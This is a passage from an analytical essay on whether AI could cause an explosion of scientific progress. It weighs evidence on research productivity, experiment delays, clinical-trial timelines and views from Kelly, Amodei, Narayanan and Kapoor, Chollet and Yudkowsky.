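Research productivity nearly always falls, but the size of the decline depends a lot on what counts as research. The decline for corn looks four times larger if research on pesticides and herbicides is left out, and cotton is an exception once that research is included. The medical results are the least reliable. Bloom and colleagues couldn't find research budgets for each disease, so they counted scientific publications, which can increase even if scientists don't do more research. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, but the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each clinical-trial publication fell from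 more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity across the whole economy comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. At that pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. According to the research blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar conclusion.

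### Harder by what measure?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million times the original density, unsurprisingly takes more people than the first.

Whether researchers became less productive depends on the scale used to measure their output. Over the 43 years in the chip study, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors that each doubling added to a chip rose about three-million-fold. Researchers therefore became 18 times less productive if we count doublings, but about 165,000 times more productive if we count transistors. Bloom and colleagues accept that they defined ideas so that a constant flow of them produces exponential growth, and that a more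 accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Doublings are the right unit for a dispute about an intelligence explosion, because the dispute is about growth rates. But the evidence then supports the premise that each doubling takes more research than the last, not that each discovery does. A doubling in 2014 may have needed many more discoveries than one in 1971, each no harder to make. The medical figures avoid part of this objection because they count years of life rather than percentages, and most of those measures fell too.

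A newer challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), uses patents to count ideas directly, linking them to census records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same overall pattern that Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per dollar of research rose across firms as a whole, even though they fell among the publicly listed companies that earlier researchers had relied on. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research went on to get about 2.6% more patents. By 2016, the figure was about 4.8%.

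Firms could be patenting more trivial inventions. To check, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. The article attributes the missing growth to markets. If breeders develop better seeds and farmers don't buy them, yields will stagnate even though the research succeeded. More generally, the article cites evidence that less productive firms have kept customers they would once have lost to more productive ones.

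*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, also finds that research has become more rewarding for the firms that do it. It infers that inventions now go out of date faster because rivals overtake them. Research could then pay well for each firm while adding little to the economy, since one firm's gain would partly be another's loss.

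I think the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

 

Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas and its researchers add 100 a year, so the stock of ideas grows by 10% a year. When the stock reaches 10,000, 100 new ideas a year add only 1%. Researchers still find ideas as easily as before, as in the patent study, but their research productivity has fallen tenfold by Bloom and colleagues' definition. Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth in its stock of patents, so on their account, too, steady growth requires more patents each year. Firms could produce those patents without spending more on research only if patents per research dollar rose as fast as the stock. Asterisk puts the rise since 1977 at about 50%, but adds that the data are too variable to be sure there was any rise at all.

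The slow-learning argument depends only on the claim that steady growth takes increasing effort, and that claim still holds. The patent study does weaken the usual explanation for it, that individual ideas have become harder to find. But Fort and colleagues caution that patents cover only some ideas, and the ones that matter most for growth may not be patented.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that people make the easiest discoveries first. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet says that physicists had made the big discoveries in quantum physics by 1930, and that nobody in information theory will ever match the 1948 paper that founded the field. Later researchers may be just as able, but the discoveries left to them are less important or more difficult.

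The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a different explanation, which he called the burden of knowledge. Newcomers have to master what others already know before they can add to a field, and there is more to master every year. They can study for longer, which shortens their working lives as researchers, or specialise more narrowly, which forces them to work in larger teams. Bloom and colleagues report that Jones found both effects: the age at which inventors get their first patent has risen, and research teams have generally grown. A researcher who retires at 65 loses an eighth of their career if they reach the frontier of their field at 30 instead of 25. If each project also needs four specialists where two used to be enough, it takes twice as much labour.

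Rising ages and team sizes have other possible causes, such as employers who demand longer qualifications or equipment that takes more people to run. But mathematicians are also older than they used to be when they first publish in a leading journal, and most of them need no equipment.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves described a third mechanism, which they call the complexity brake. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argue that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories have to become. Their main example is the brain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons, so understanding the brain gets harder as we learn more. On this account, later discoveries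 become harder because each answer shows that the original question was bigger than it seemed, not because the easy questions have gone.

Allen and Greaves argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity but allowed that one might happen eventually. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that they had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. His main answer to the complexity brake is that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome that specifies it. He puts the genome's information at about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed. He thinks much of the brain's apparent complexity comes from repeated patterns and from learning.

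The size of the genome limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but short instructions can produce something that is very hard to understand. Biologists have had the full genetic sequence of many simple organisms for years and still can't predict everything those organisms do.

A better reply is that AI may not require an understanding of the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument in steps and lists three routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Commenters on a 2011 forum thread, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, thought Allen focused too much on reproducing human intelligence. They were mostly right, since developers built the language models of 2026 by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, without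 a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake could still apply to neuroscience and medicine, where researchers cannot choose a simpler body to study.

Of the three mechanisms, AI would help most with the burden of knowledge, because a company can train a model on a field's literature once and then run thousands of copies, whereas each human researcher needs years of education. If the easy discoveries have already been made, AI may make the difficult ones practical to pursue. AI might also ease the complexity brake by handling theories too complicated for any person to hold in mind, although it would still need data to build them.

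### Chollet's simulation

Chollet tried to show with a simulation that the first mechanism is enough to keep progress linear. He imagines a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact between 0 and 100 and requires a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each picks the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries have a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

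The second score is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second, so this is not the exponential decline he describes, in which each score would be the same fraction of the one before. At a constant 39%, the third researcher would have scored only 120, and the combined total could never have passed about 1,300, however many researchers followed, but the first three alone reached 1,357.

The totals after one, two and three researchers, 801, 1,111 and 1,357, look more like a square-root rule, in which four times the effort gives twice the impact. We would expect this if the discoveries were scattered evenly over a square, with effort along the bottom and impact up the side. Researchers start with the discoveries that have the most impact per unit of effort, perhaps only those with a ratio of at least four. These lie in a thin triangle along the left-hand edge. If researchers lower the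 minimum ratio to two, the triangle becomes twice as wide, so it holds twice as many discoveries and twice as much impact. But the discoveries in it also take twice as much effort on average, so the total effort is four times as great.

The difference matters because each rule gives a different forecast when the number of researchers grows exponentially:

| Rule | First researcher | Second | Third | Total impact as researchers multiply |
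|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet's simulation | 801 | 310 | 246 | – |
| Each scores 39% of the one before | 801 | 310 | 120 | levels off |
| The second scores a half of the first, the third a third, and so on | 801 | 401 | 267 | grows linearly |
| Total follows the square root of effort | 801 | 332 | 255 | grows exponentially, at half the rate of effort |

Chollet concludes that exponential effort produces linear progress. That would follow from the third row, but his simulation fits the last row better. The square-root rule eventually fails. With 100 discoveries, it holds for about the first 17 researchers. Returns then fall faster, and no discoveries are left after about 50 researchers. With a million discoveries, the rule would hold for about the first 170,000 researchers.

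His forecast for AI has the same weakness. He models an AI that works faster with each discovery it makes about AI, but assumes each discovery is smaller than the last by a constant factor. Its total knowledge and speed therefore each approach a ceiling, and progress dies away. If the square-root rule applied instead, an AI whose speed was proportional to its knowledge would neither explode nor stagnate, but make steady linear progress on the same hardware until the pool ran low.

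Chollet's model doesn't show that real science follows a square-root rule. He had no data, so he assumed every level of impact and effort was equally likely, and a different assumption would give a different curve. His researchers also know in advance how much effort each discovery will take and how much it will matter. If they chose blindly, the first and tenth researchers would do about equally well, and scores would fall only as the pool of discoveries emptied. He concedes that if the pool were unlimited, progress would be proportional to effort.

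### New fields and new instruments

In practice, the pool of possible discoveries grows. Chollet's own example is the transistor, which opened up a new field of transistor applications. He argues that such breakthroughs also come from a finite pool and that researchers make the easiest ones first, so new fields open at a steady rate even as more researchers look for them. But this argument applies the same model to breakthroughs, again without data to support it.

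Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the whole economy fell by a factor of 41 over a period that included the arrival of computers and biotechnology. They considered the possibility that research gets harder within each technology while growth continues because people keep inventing new ones, from steam power to semiconductors to gene editing. But if new technologies had fully made up for the decline in old ones, research productivity across the economy would have stayed constant. Productivity did rise slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when economic growth recovered, but the improvement didn't last.

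Bloom and colleagues leave open the possibility that nearly all the extra researchers went into improving existing technologies, while the same number as before looked for new ones and were as productive as ever. They think this unlikely, because they see no reason why a growing research workforce would avoid the most productive kind of work.

New instruments, unlike new fields, make known problems cheaper to solve. Sequencing the first human genome took an international project more than a decade, but a laboratory can now sequence one in about a day. In Chollet's model, this would amount to cutting the cost of many discoveries at once, after which researchers would again take the best ones first. Economy-wide figures already include both the benefits of such instruments and the money spent developing them. New fields and instruments have therefore slowed the rise in costs without reversing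 it, at least for the kinds of progress that show up in economic growth.

### When AI supplies the effort

Human science never grew explosively, in large part because progress kept getting harder. Each generation of researchers had better tools and more knowledge than the last, but it also faced harder problems, which offset the advantage. Societies kept up the pace by putting more people and money into research, but they can't do that indefinitely, because discoveries don't themselves produce more researchers.

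AI could change this, as Clark argues, by taking over part of the work. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right that the main constraint is how little each researcher now achieves, then adding vast numbers of AI researchers is the right remedy. If Fort and colleagues are right, the constraint may lie somewhere that more researchers can't help. (Nathan Goldschlag, who co-wrote the patent study, works at the organisation.) The strongest evidence for premise 2 is therefore also a good argument for expecting a lot from AI. Chollet partly agrees, saying that a self-improving AI could make linear progress, or better, if its computing resources grew exponentially.

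A one-time increase in research effort would not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The US economy has needed research effort to double every 13 years, so a tenfold increase equals about 43 years of that growth. If the increase arrived all at once, progress would speed up sharply, then slow again as further discoveries required more effort. Progress would keep accelerating only if research kept increasing the capacity for more research, for example by reducing the computation AI systems need, so that the same computers could do the work of more researchers.

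Whether that could outpace rising costs depends on how steeply they rise, which varies greatly between fields. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity by only about 13%, while each doubling of productivity in the whole economy reduced it more than tenfold. Chip research became so much more expensive mainly because the industry achieved so many doublings.

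AI might increase some inputs to research more than others. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in money, which pays for laboratories, field trials and materials as well as people's time. AI could quickly provide a corn-breeding programme with a thousand more breeders, but they would still need land to plant and would have to wait until harvest to measure the yield.

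## Why experiments take calendar time

According to premise 3 of the slow-learning argument, experiments in much of science, as in corn breeding, take calendar time that faster thinking does not shorten.

### Kelly's case against thinkism

In his 2008 essay, Kelly traces the error to "a confusion between intelligence and work". He had read in an article from the Singularity Institute, a group that promoted research on superhuman AI, that even humans could probably overcome certain difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly sees the confusion in this remark, because centuries of thought cannot replace a measurement that nobody has made.

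In his example of the ageing cell, how long the experiments take depends on the cell's metabolism. If an AI thought a million times faster than a person, it would therefore be ready to start the next experiment sooner, but it would have to wait just as long for the results.

Kelly's other main example is the particle collider. Physicists could become a thousand times smarter, he writes, but without a collider "they will know nothing new". Particles collide in far less than a second, so the delay here comes from building the machine, which takes years. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first switched it on in September 2008. Within three weeks, a fault shut it down for more than a year. Physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, 48 years after theorists had predicted it.

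Cleverer physicists might find something in old data or design a cheaper machine, so "nothing new" is too strong. But the Higgs boson illustrates Kelly's point well. Physicists had worked out the theory by 1964, but nobody knew whether it was right until the machine had run.

Kelly's concession that AI would speed up science became firmer over time. In 2008 he hoped the acceleration would be significant, and in a 2017 essay he said it certainly would be, partly because AI will ask questions no human would. He rules out instant discoveries even in the first year after a superhuman AI appears, but that is compatible with science going ten times faster over the following decade, which many people would call an explosion.

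In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly adds that persistent scientists sometimes beat clever ones because they repeat an experiment until it works. This doesn't help his case much, because a machine can also be extremely persistent.

### Where the time goes

Experiments are slow for several reasons, and intelligence doesn't help equally with all of them.

| Source of delay | Example | What might shorten it |
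|---|---|---|
| The process under study has its own pace | A tumour grows, a crop ripens | A faster-growing organism, a simulation, an early sign of the outcome |
| One experiment must finish before anyone can design the next | A drug fails in animals and chemists redesign it | Better predictions, or several designs tested at once |
| Engineers must build the instrument | A collider, a new kind of microscope | More money and labour, or a smaller design |
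| Enough cases must accumulate | Infections in a vaccine trial, rare particle collisions | More participants, or a treatment with a larger effect |
| People must approve and take part | Regulators review a drug, patients volunteer | New rules, better recruitment |

Clinical trials face most of these delays at once. Dasey writes in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* that their pace depends on how fast the disease progresses, patients are recruited and organisations mobilise. He also expects AI to create some new delays. If an AI system designed a different combination of drugs for every cancer patient, regulators would first have to decide whether they were approving each combination, the method or the AI system.

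In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, argues that some trials are slow mainly because the drugs are weak. He says the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large trials to tell whether it is worth taking.

Under the usual standards, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. If d is 0.1, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If d is 0.5, each needs 64. A drug that is five times as effective therefore needs only a twenty-fifth as many patients, and doctors can recruit 128 people much faster than 3,200. But if the benefit takes five years to appear, the smaller trial will also take five years.

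### Waiting time and throughput

Throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time, can rise while each experiment still takes as long as before. Suppose a company starts ten trials a year and each lasts seven years. Once the first trials finish, it gets ten results a year. If AI then lets it start a hundred trials a year, it will eventually get a hundred results a year, but the extra results will start arriving only after seven years.

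Kelly would be right about those seven years. From the eighth year on, the company would learn ten times as fast as before, even though no trial had become quicker.

A fixed waiting time doesn't rule out exponential growth. If each trial takes seven years and the number of new trials doubles every year, the number of results also doubles every year, after a seven-year delay. The delay limits growth only when researchers need the results of one set of trials before they can start the next. If each finished trial led to two new ones, and no others could start, the number of trials would double every seven years, or grow by about 10% a year. So this argument against an intelligence explosion works only if experiments are slow and also depend on the results of earlier ones.

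### The speed-up formula

When part of a project cannot go any faster, a simple formula gives the effect of speeding up the rest. Let s be the fraction of the project's time that nobody can shorten, and suppose that everything else runs k times faster. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the fixed part still takes s and the rest takes (1 − s) ÷ k, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k).

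Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Computer scientists use the law to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025) applies it to science. He calculates that if AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 65% faster.

A hypothetical ten-year project has three years of planning and analysis and seven years of trials, so s is 0.7. If AI does the planning and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years. If AI does them instantly, the project still takes seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. The table compares this project with others that involve less waiting.

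| Share that cannot go faster (s) | Rest goes 2 times faster | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

The top row puts Kelly's argument in numbers. Once thinking is ten times faster, making it infinitely fast saves less than four more months out of ten years. The result depends heavily on s. In the bottom row, a project that spends only one-tenth of its time waiting could go up to ten times as fast.

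The formula's weakness is that it fixes s in advance. Duraisamy himself warns that the proportions could change once AI becomes capable enough. Suppose the seven years of trials consisted of three rounds, in which the first two drugs failed after two years each and the third succeeded after three. If the researchers had picked the third drug first, they would have avoided four years of failed trials without running any trial faster. If thinking were also instant, the project would take three years instead of ten, a speed-up of 3.3.

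The researchers could also have finished in three years, without predicting any better, by testing all three drugs at once, provided they had thought of all three at the start. If they designed the third drug only after seeing what went wrong with the other two, they could not have run all three trials together, and only better prediction would have saved those four years.

Choosing well which drugs to test can cut the number of rounds of testing to one, but even a drug that works has to be tested. Once a project is down to one round, it can speed up only if the trial itself gets shorter.

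### Anissimov's reply

Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He proposes four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose the most useful experiments to run. He thinks a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand. This last proposal concerns premise 4, but the other three can be tested here.

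He cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines carrying out hundreds of millions of experiments. This would enormously increase throughput. It could also reduce waiting, because a large enough batch of experiments can sometimes replace a long sequence of them.

Running experiments in parallel can save time, but the number of experiments needed rises steeply as the time shrinks. Suppose a researcher wants to find which of 1,024 doses of a drug is the lowest that works, and each test takes a month. If she tests one dose at a time, she can start in the middle and halve the range with each result, which takes ten tests and ten months. If she can run 31 tests at once, she can spread them evenly over the whole range in the first month and over the remaining gap in the second, which takes 62 tests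 and two months. If she can run 1,023 tests at once, she needs only one month.

This works because she can list every possible dose beforehand. A biologist who doesn't yet know which protein matters, or that the protein exists, can't write such a list. Anissimov's warehouses would help a great deal with searches through known possibilities and much less with research where each question depends on the previous result.

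To save material, he would replace weights dropped from the Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. Smaller experiments are often faster as well. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes about 3.2 seconds to fall 50 metres and about 0.03 seconds to fall 5 millimetres. Shrinking the distance speeds up diffusion even more, because the time a molecule takes to diffuse across a gap is proportional to the square of the distance. A chamber a tenth as wide therefore mixes its contents by diffusion about a hundred times faster. But shrinking the apparatus does not speed up the organism being studied. A human cell that divides about once a day in a large dish divides at about the same rate in a small one.

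Anissimov doubts that the speed of cells is a firm limit. He suggests that chemists might build networks of reactions that imitate a cell and run faster, though they would have to check these networks against real cells. He argues more convincingly that doctors might extend life by repairing damage faster than it builds up. Kelly assumes they must first understand how cells age, but this easier route could save decades of research. Researchers would still have to wait years to measure how much longer the treated patients lived.

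Anissimov's historical evidence is the Second World War. He lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers as products of those six years, and guesses that innovation was three or four times faster than in a similar period before the war. The list exaggerates, because radar and a flying jet both existed before the fighting started. Still, the war is decent evidence that money, people and urgency can speed up research without changing the speed of any natural process. It doesn't support his more ambitious suggestion that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds rather than months.

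### Simulations and early indicators

Anissimov also expects simulation to replace much physical experiment. Responding to this general idea in 2017, Kelly argued that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and that adding detail eventually makes it slower than reality. For example, he says a model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He accepts that simplified models help researchers discard unpromising ideas.

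Most scientists don't need a complete simulation. Astronomers can calculate a planet's position a hundred years from now in a fraction of a second. They leave out its weather, its rocks and nearly everything else, because those details barely affect its orbit. Biologists often don't know which details they can leave out, and they usually find out by comparing their simulations with experiments.

Anissimov agrees with Kelly that physical experiments must verify a model, but he thinks an AI can then use the verified part at enormous speed. He points out that engineers now design large bridges by routine calculation from known physical laws. This is a good reply where new cases resemble the ones already checked, but a drug that acts on the body in a new way may not resemble them closely enough.

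Kelly also overlooks the data from long studies that have already been done. Suppose a hospital took blood samples from thousands of 40-year-olds and followed them until they were 80. Researchers could test a model of ageing against those records in an afternoon, because the forty years have already passed. They couldn't test a new drug this way, since nobody in the records took it, but they could test much of the biology that a simulation of the drug would depend on.

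Dasey thinks simulation works where it closely matches reality and fails where researchers don't fully understand the system. He notes that developers of self-driving cars have used simulation extensively, yet the cars have taken far longer than people predicted because the unusual situations on real roads are practically endless.

Another way to save time is to measure something that changes early, known as a surrogate endpoint. A trial of a dementia drug, for example, might look for a change in the blood after six months instead of waiting ten years for symptoms. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks regulators to prepare standards for surrogate endpoints, especially in ageing and diseases of the nervous system. He also wants them to consider AI predictions of toxicity in place of tests on several animal species, and synthetic control arms, in which existing data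 replace some of the untreated patients a trial would otherwise have to recruit.

Early indicators can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, and they had drugs that suppressed them. When a large American trial compared these drugs with a placebo, patients given either of two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given the placebo. Measuring heartbeats alone could not have revealed this harm, because the drugs did suppress the irregular beats.

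Researchers have to wait for the final outcome at least once to learn whether an early indicator can be trusted for a particular kind of treatment. After that, similar treatments can be tested faster. Simulations and early indicators therefore save the most time where researchers have already done a lot of slow work, and the least in new areas of biology, where people most want AI to make discoveries.

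### What the Covid-19 vaccines skipped

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known case of medical research going much faster than usual. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days and gave the first volunteer a dose in March. By December, regulators in Britain and the United States had authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech for emergency use. Amodei puts the total at nine months and says it arguably should have been about two.

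Much of the time saved came from removing delays that people had created. Companies normally finish one phase of testing, study the results and raise money before beginning the next, but this time they overlapped the phases. Governments promised to buy doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked, so factories could start production early, and regulators reviewed data as they came in. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had also already shown scientists which protein to target.

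Other delays remained in the Pfizer vaccine trial. The two doses had to be three weeks apart, and researchers began to count infections only a week after the second, so a volunteer's first four weeks added nothing to the main result. Then the researchers had to wait for people to catch Covid-19. The trial had more than 43,000 participants, and the main analysis relied on 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. American regulators also asked for about two months of safety data after the final dose.

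The trial's large size shortened the wait for results. The researchers couldn't make anybody catch the virus sooner, but enrolling more people let them observe cases faster. Fewer than one in a hundred people in the placebo group fell ill during the period analysed. With a tenth as many volunteers, the researchers would have had about 17 cases by the same date and would have waited much longer for a clear answer. Widespread infection during the pandemic also shortened the trial because cases accumulated faster.

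Amodei's two months would have required a different kind of trial. The dosing schedule would have taken four of the roughly eight weeks after the first dose in March, leaving very little time to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers and count infections. Regulators would probably have had to rely on antibody levels, an early indicator, or on trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Either might have been worth the risk when thousands of people were dying every day. But regulators could not have known in 2020 how much protection would remain after a year, whichever method they used.

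Most diseases are harder to study this way. Covid-19 was common, its symptoms appeared within days of infection, and the vaccines were about 95% effective against it in the trials. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would have to detect a smaller effect on a condition that takes decades to develop. The vaccines are good evidence that institutions can remove years of delay when they try, but weaker evidence about diseases whose slow development causes most of the delay.

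### Amodei's compressed century

Like Kelly, Amodei rejects the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. But he disagrees with Kelly about the following decade, predicting that powerful AI will achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in the next 50 to 100. He calls this the compressed 21st century.

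His estimate depends on the claim that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that small projects with little funding often succeed. He also believes that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

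Amodei's main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. He says that people had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how they could use it. Some of that delay was a failure of imagination, but in 1987 scientists had found only a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. Experiments showed that it was part of an immune system only in 2007, and researchers turned it into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. An AI system might have guessed the function much sooner, but for most of those 25 years biologists were missing facts as well as ideas. It is also unclear how much talent explains why the same people keep making discoveries, because successful scientists get more money, better equipment and better students.

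He is sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year. He argues that experiments have an unavoidable delay and that researchers must repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. By the speed-up formula, even a tenfold acceleration of a single project requires s to be no more than 0.1, so a ten-year project could include at most one year of unavoidable waiting.

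Amodei allows for roughly that much, putting the time to get a highly effective drug through trials at about a year. Yet in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the typical time in the American and European regulatory pipelines as seven to eight years. The difference matters a great deal to his forecast. Suppose AI makes discoveries ten times as fast as people do, and each discovery reaches patients after a fixed delay:

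| Delay before patients benefit | Progress reaching patients after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 ordinary years' worth | 90 ordinary years' worth |
| 7.5 years | None | 25 ordinary years' worth |

These figures leave out drugs that were already in trials when the AI arrived. With a delay of one year, the result is close to Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. With today's delay, patients would get no treatments from the new discoveries for most of the decade, and then many within a short time. His forecast for medicine therefore depends on much shorter trials as well as brilliant AI biologists, although laboratory knowledge could grow quickly with either delay.

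He seems to recognise this. The 2026 essay warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the approval system by producing many more candidate drugs than regulators can handle. He expects drugs with larger effects to pass through faster under existing rules, but wants agencies to set standards now for replacing some slow tests with simulations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), Amodei repeats that powerful AI might work 10 to 100 times faster than a person but that the response time of the physical world may limit it. He thought then that such AI could be only one or two years away. The 5 to 10 years begin when it arrives, so nobody will be able to check the forecast for some time.

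### Narayanan and Kapoor's decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transformation, over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they think AI will change the world as those did, through a long series of steps that people have to take.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan describes four steps. Researchers invent a method, such as a language model, companies turn it into products, a few people adopt them early, and organisations eventually adapt how they work. Each step has its own speed limits, and there is a big gap between a model that does well in tests and a product that people can rely on. Speeding up the first step brings a better model sooner, but a hospital still has to buy it, check it and retrain its staff.

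This forecast differs from Amodei's largely because they estimate different things. Amodei estimates how fast biologists could make discoveries and turn them into treatments, while Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how long AI will take to change society. Cures could arrive within ten years even if most offices and factories took thirty to reorganise. Amodei also argues that medicine is unusual because doctors generally use new drugs once they are available, so the slow spread of electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly new treatments will spread.

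The two sides disagree about science itself. In *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan question the prediction that AI will bring a century of progress in a decade. They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce more and more without a matching increase in progress. AI could make this worse if it mostly adds papers. Amodei would answer that he is describing an AI system that designs and directs experiments, not one that helps people write articles. That is a fair answer about the AI he imagines, but scientists may not use AI that way first.

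The biologist Ran Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that computers took more than a decade to produce clear productivity gains, which came in the late 1990s only after organisations had changed how they worked. He expects science to follow the same path with AI, or a worse one, for reasons that have little to do with how good the AI is.

Comparisons between AI and earlier technologies may not hold. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's first effects may be gradual but argues that this doesn't make it continuous with past technologies. Electricity could not redesign a factory to make better use of it, but an AI system might help a hospital rewrite its procedures, train its staff and gather the evidence regulators want. That would shorten some of the steps Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. However, AI couldn't shorten a trial by making patients recover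 faster unless it had also found a better drug.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their view would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. They conclude that people needn't worry as much about how fast AI capability develops, since AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. Their argument is about AI's effects on the world and gives no reason to think that capability itself will grow slowly.

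## How much a better thinker can learn from each experiment

Premise 4 is that better thinking cannot replace observation, and the dispute is over how much observation a discovery takes. Anissimov guesses that ten experiments could do the work of a thousand. If he is right, and experiments take up most of the time spent on research, an AI could do a century's research in about a year, even if cells grew no faster.

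### Yudkowsky's alien message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, made the best-known case for this view in two essays from May 2008. One of them, *That Alien Message*, is mostly a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after six weeks, when people have recorded about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte.

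The bits form a grid. After years of analysis, two theories about it survive. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to discredit the automaton theory. Physicists work out laws of motion for the objects. The third grid forces a major revision, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

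Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the most likely theory. He accepts that there is a limit, since each extra bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But he thinks human science is so far from this limit that it is a poor guide to what a better reasoner could do.

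Medicine offers some support. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, compared two sets of papers with no citations between them. One set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes, have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them, and a small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. The evidence he used had been published for years. An AI that had read every medical paper might find many more such connections, although doctors would still have to run the trials.

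Yudkowsky's story supports his case less than it seems to. A planet full of geniuses spent years studying half a megabyte of data and could not choose between two theories. Then 128 new bits almost settled the question. The geniuses needed very little new data, but they had to wait ten years for it.

The problem in the story is also easier than most scientific problems, because the data contain no errors and a short set of laws explains everything in the pictures. Fundamental physics may be like that, but much of biology results from evolutionary accidents. Someone who knew the laws of physics perfectly still could not deduce which protein a human cell uses for a particular repair, because evolution could have produced a different one.

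### What Einstein had to work with

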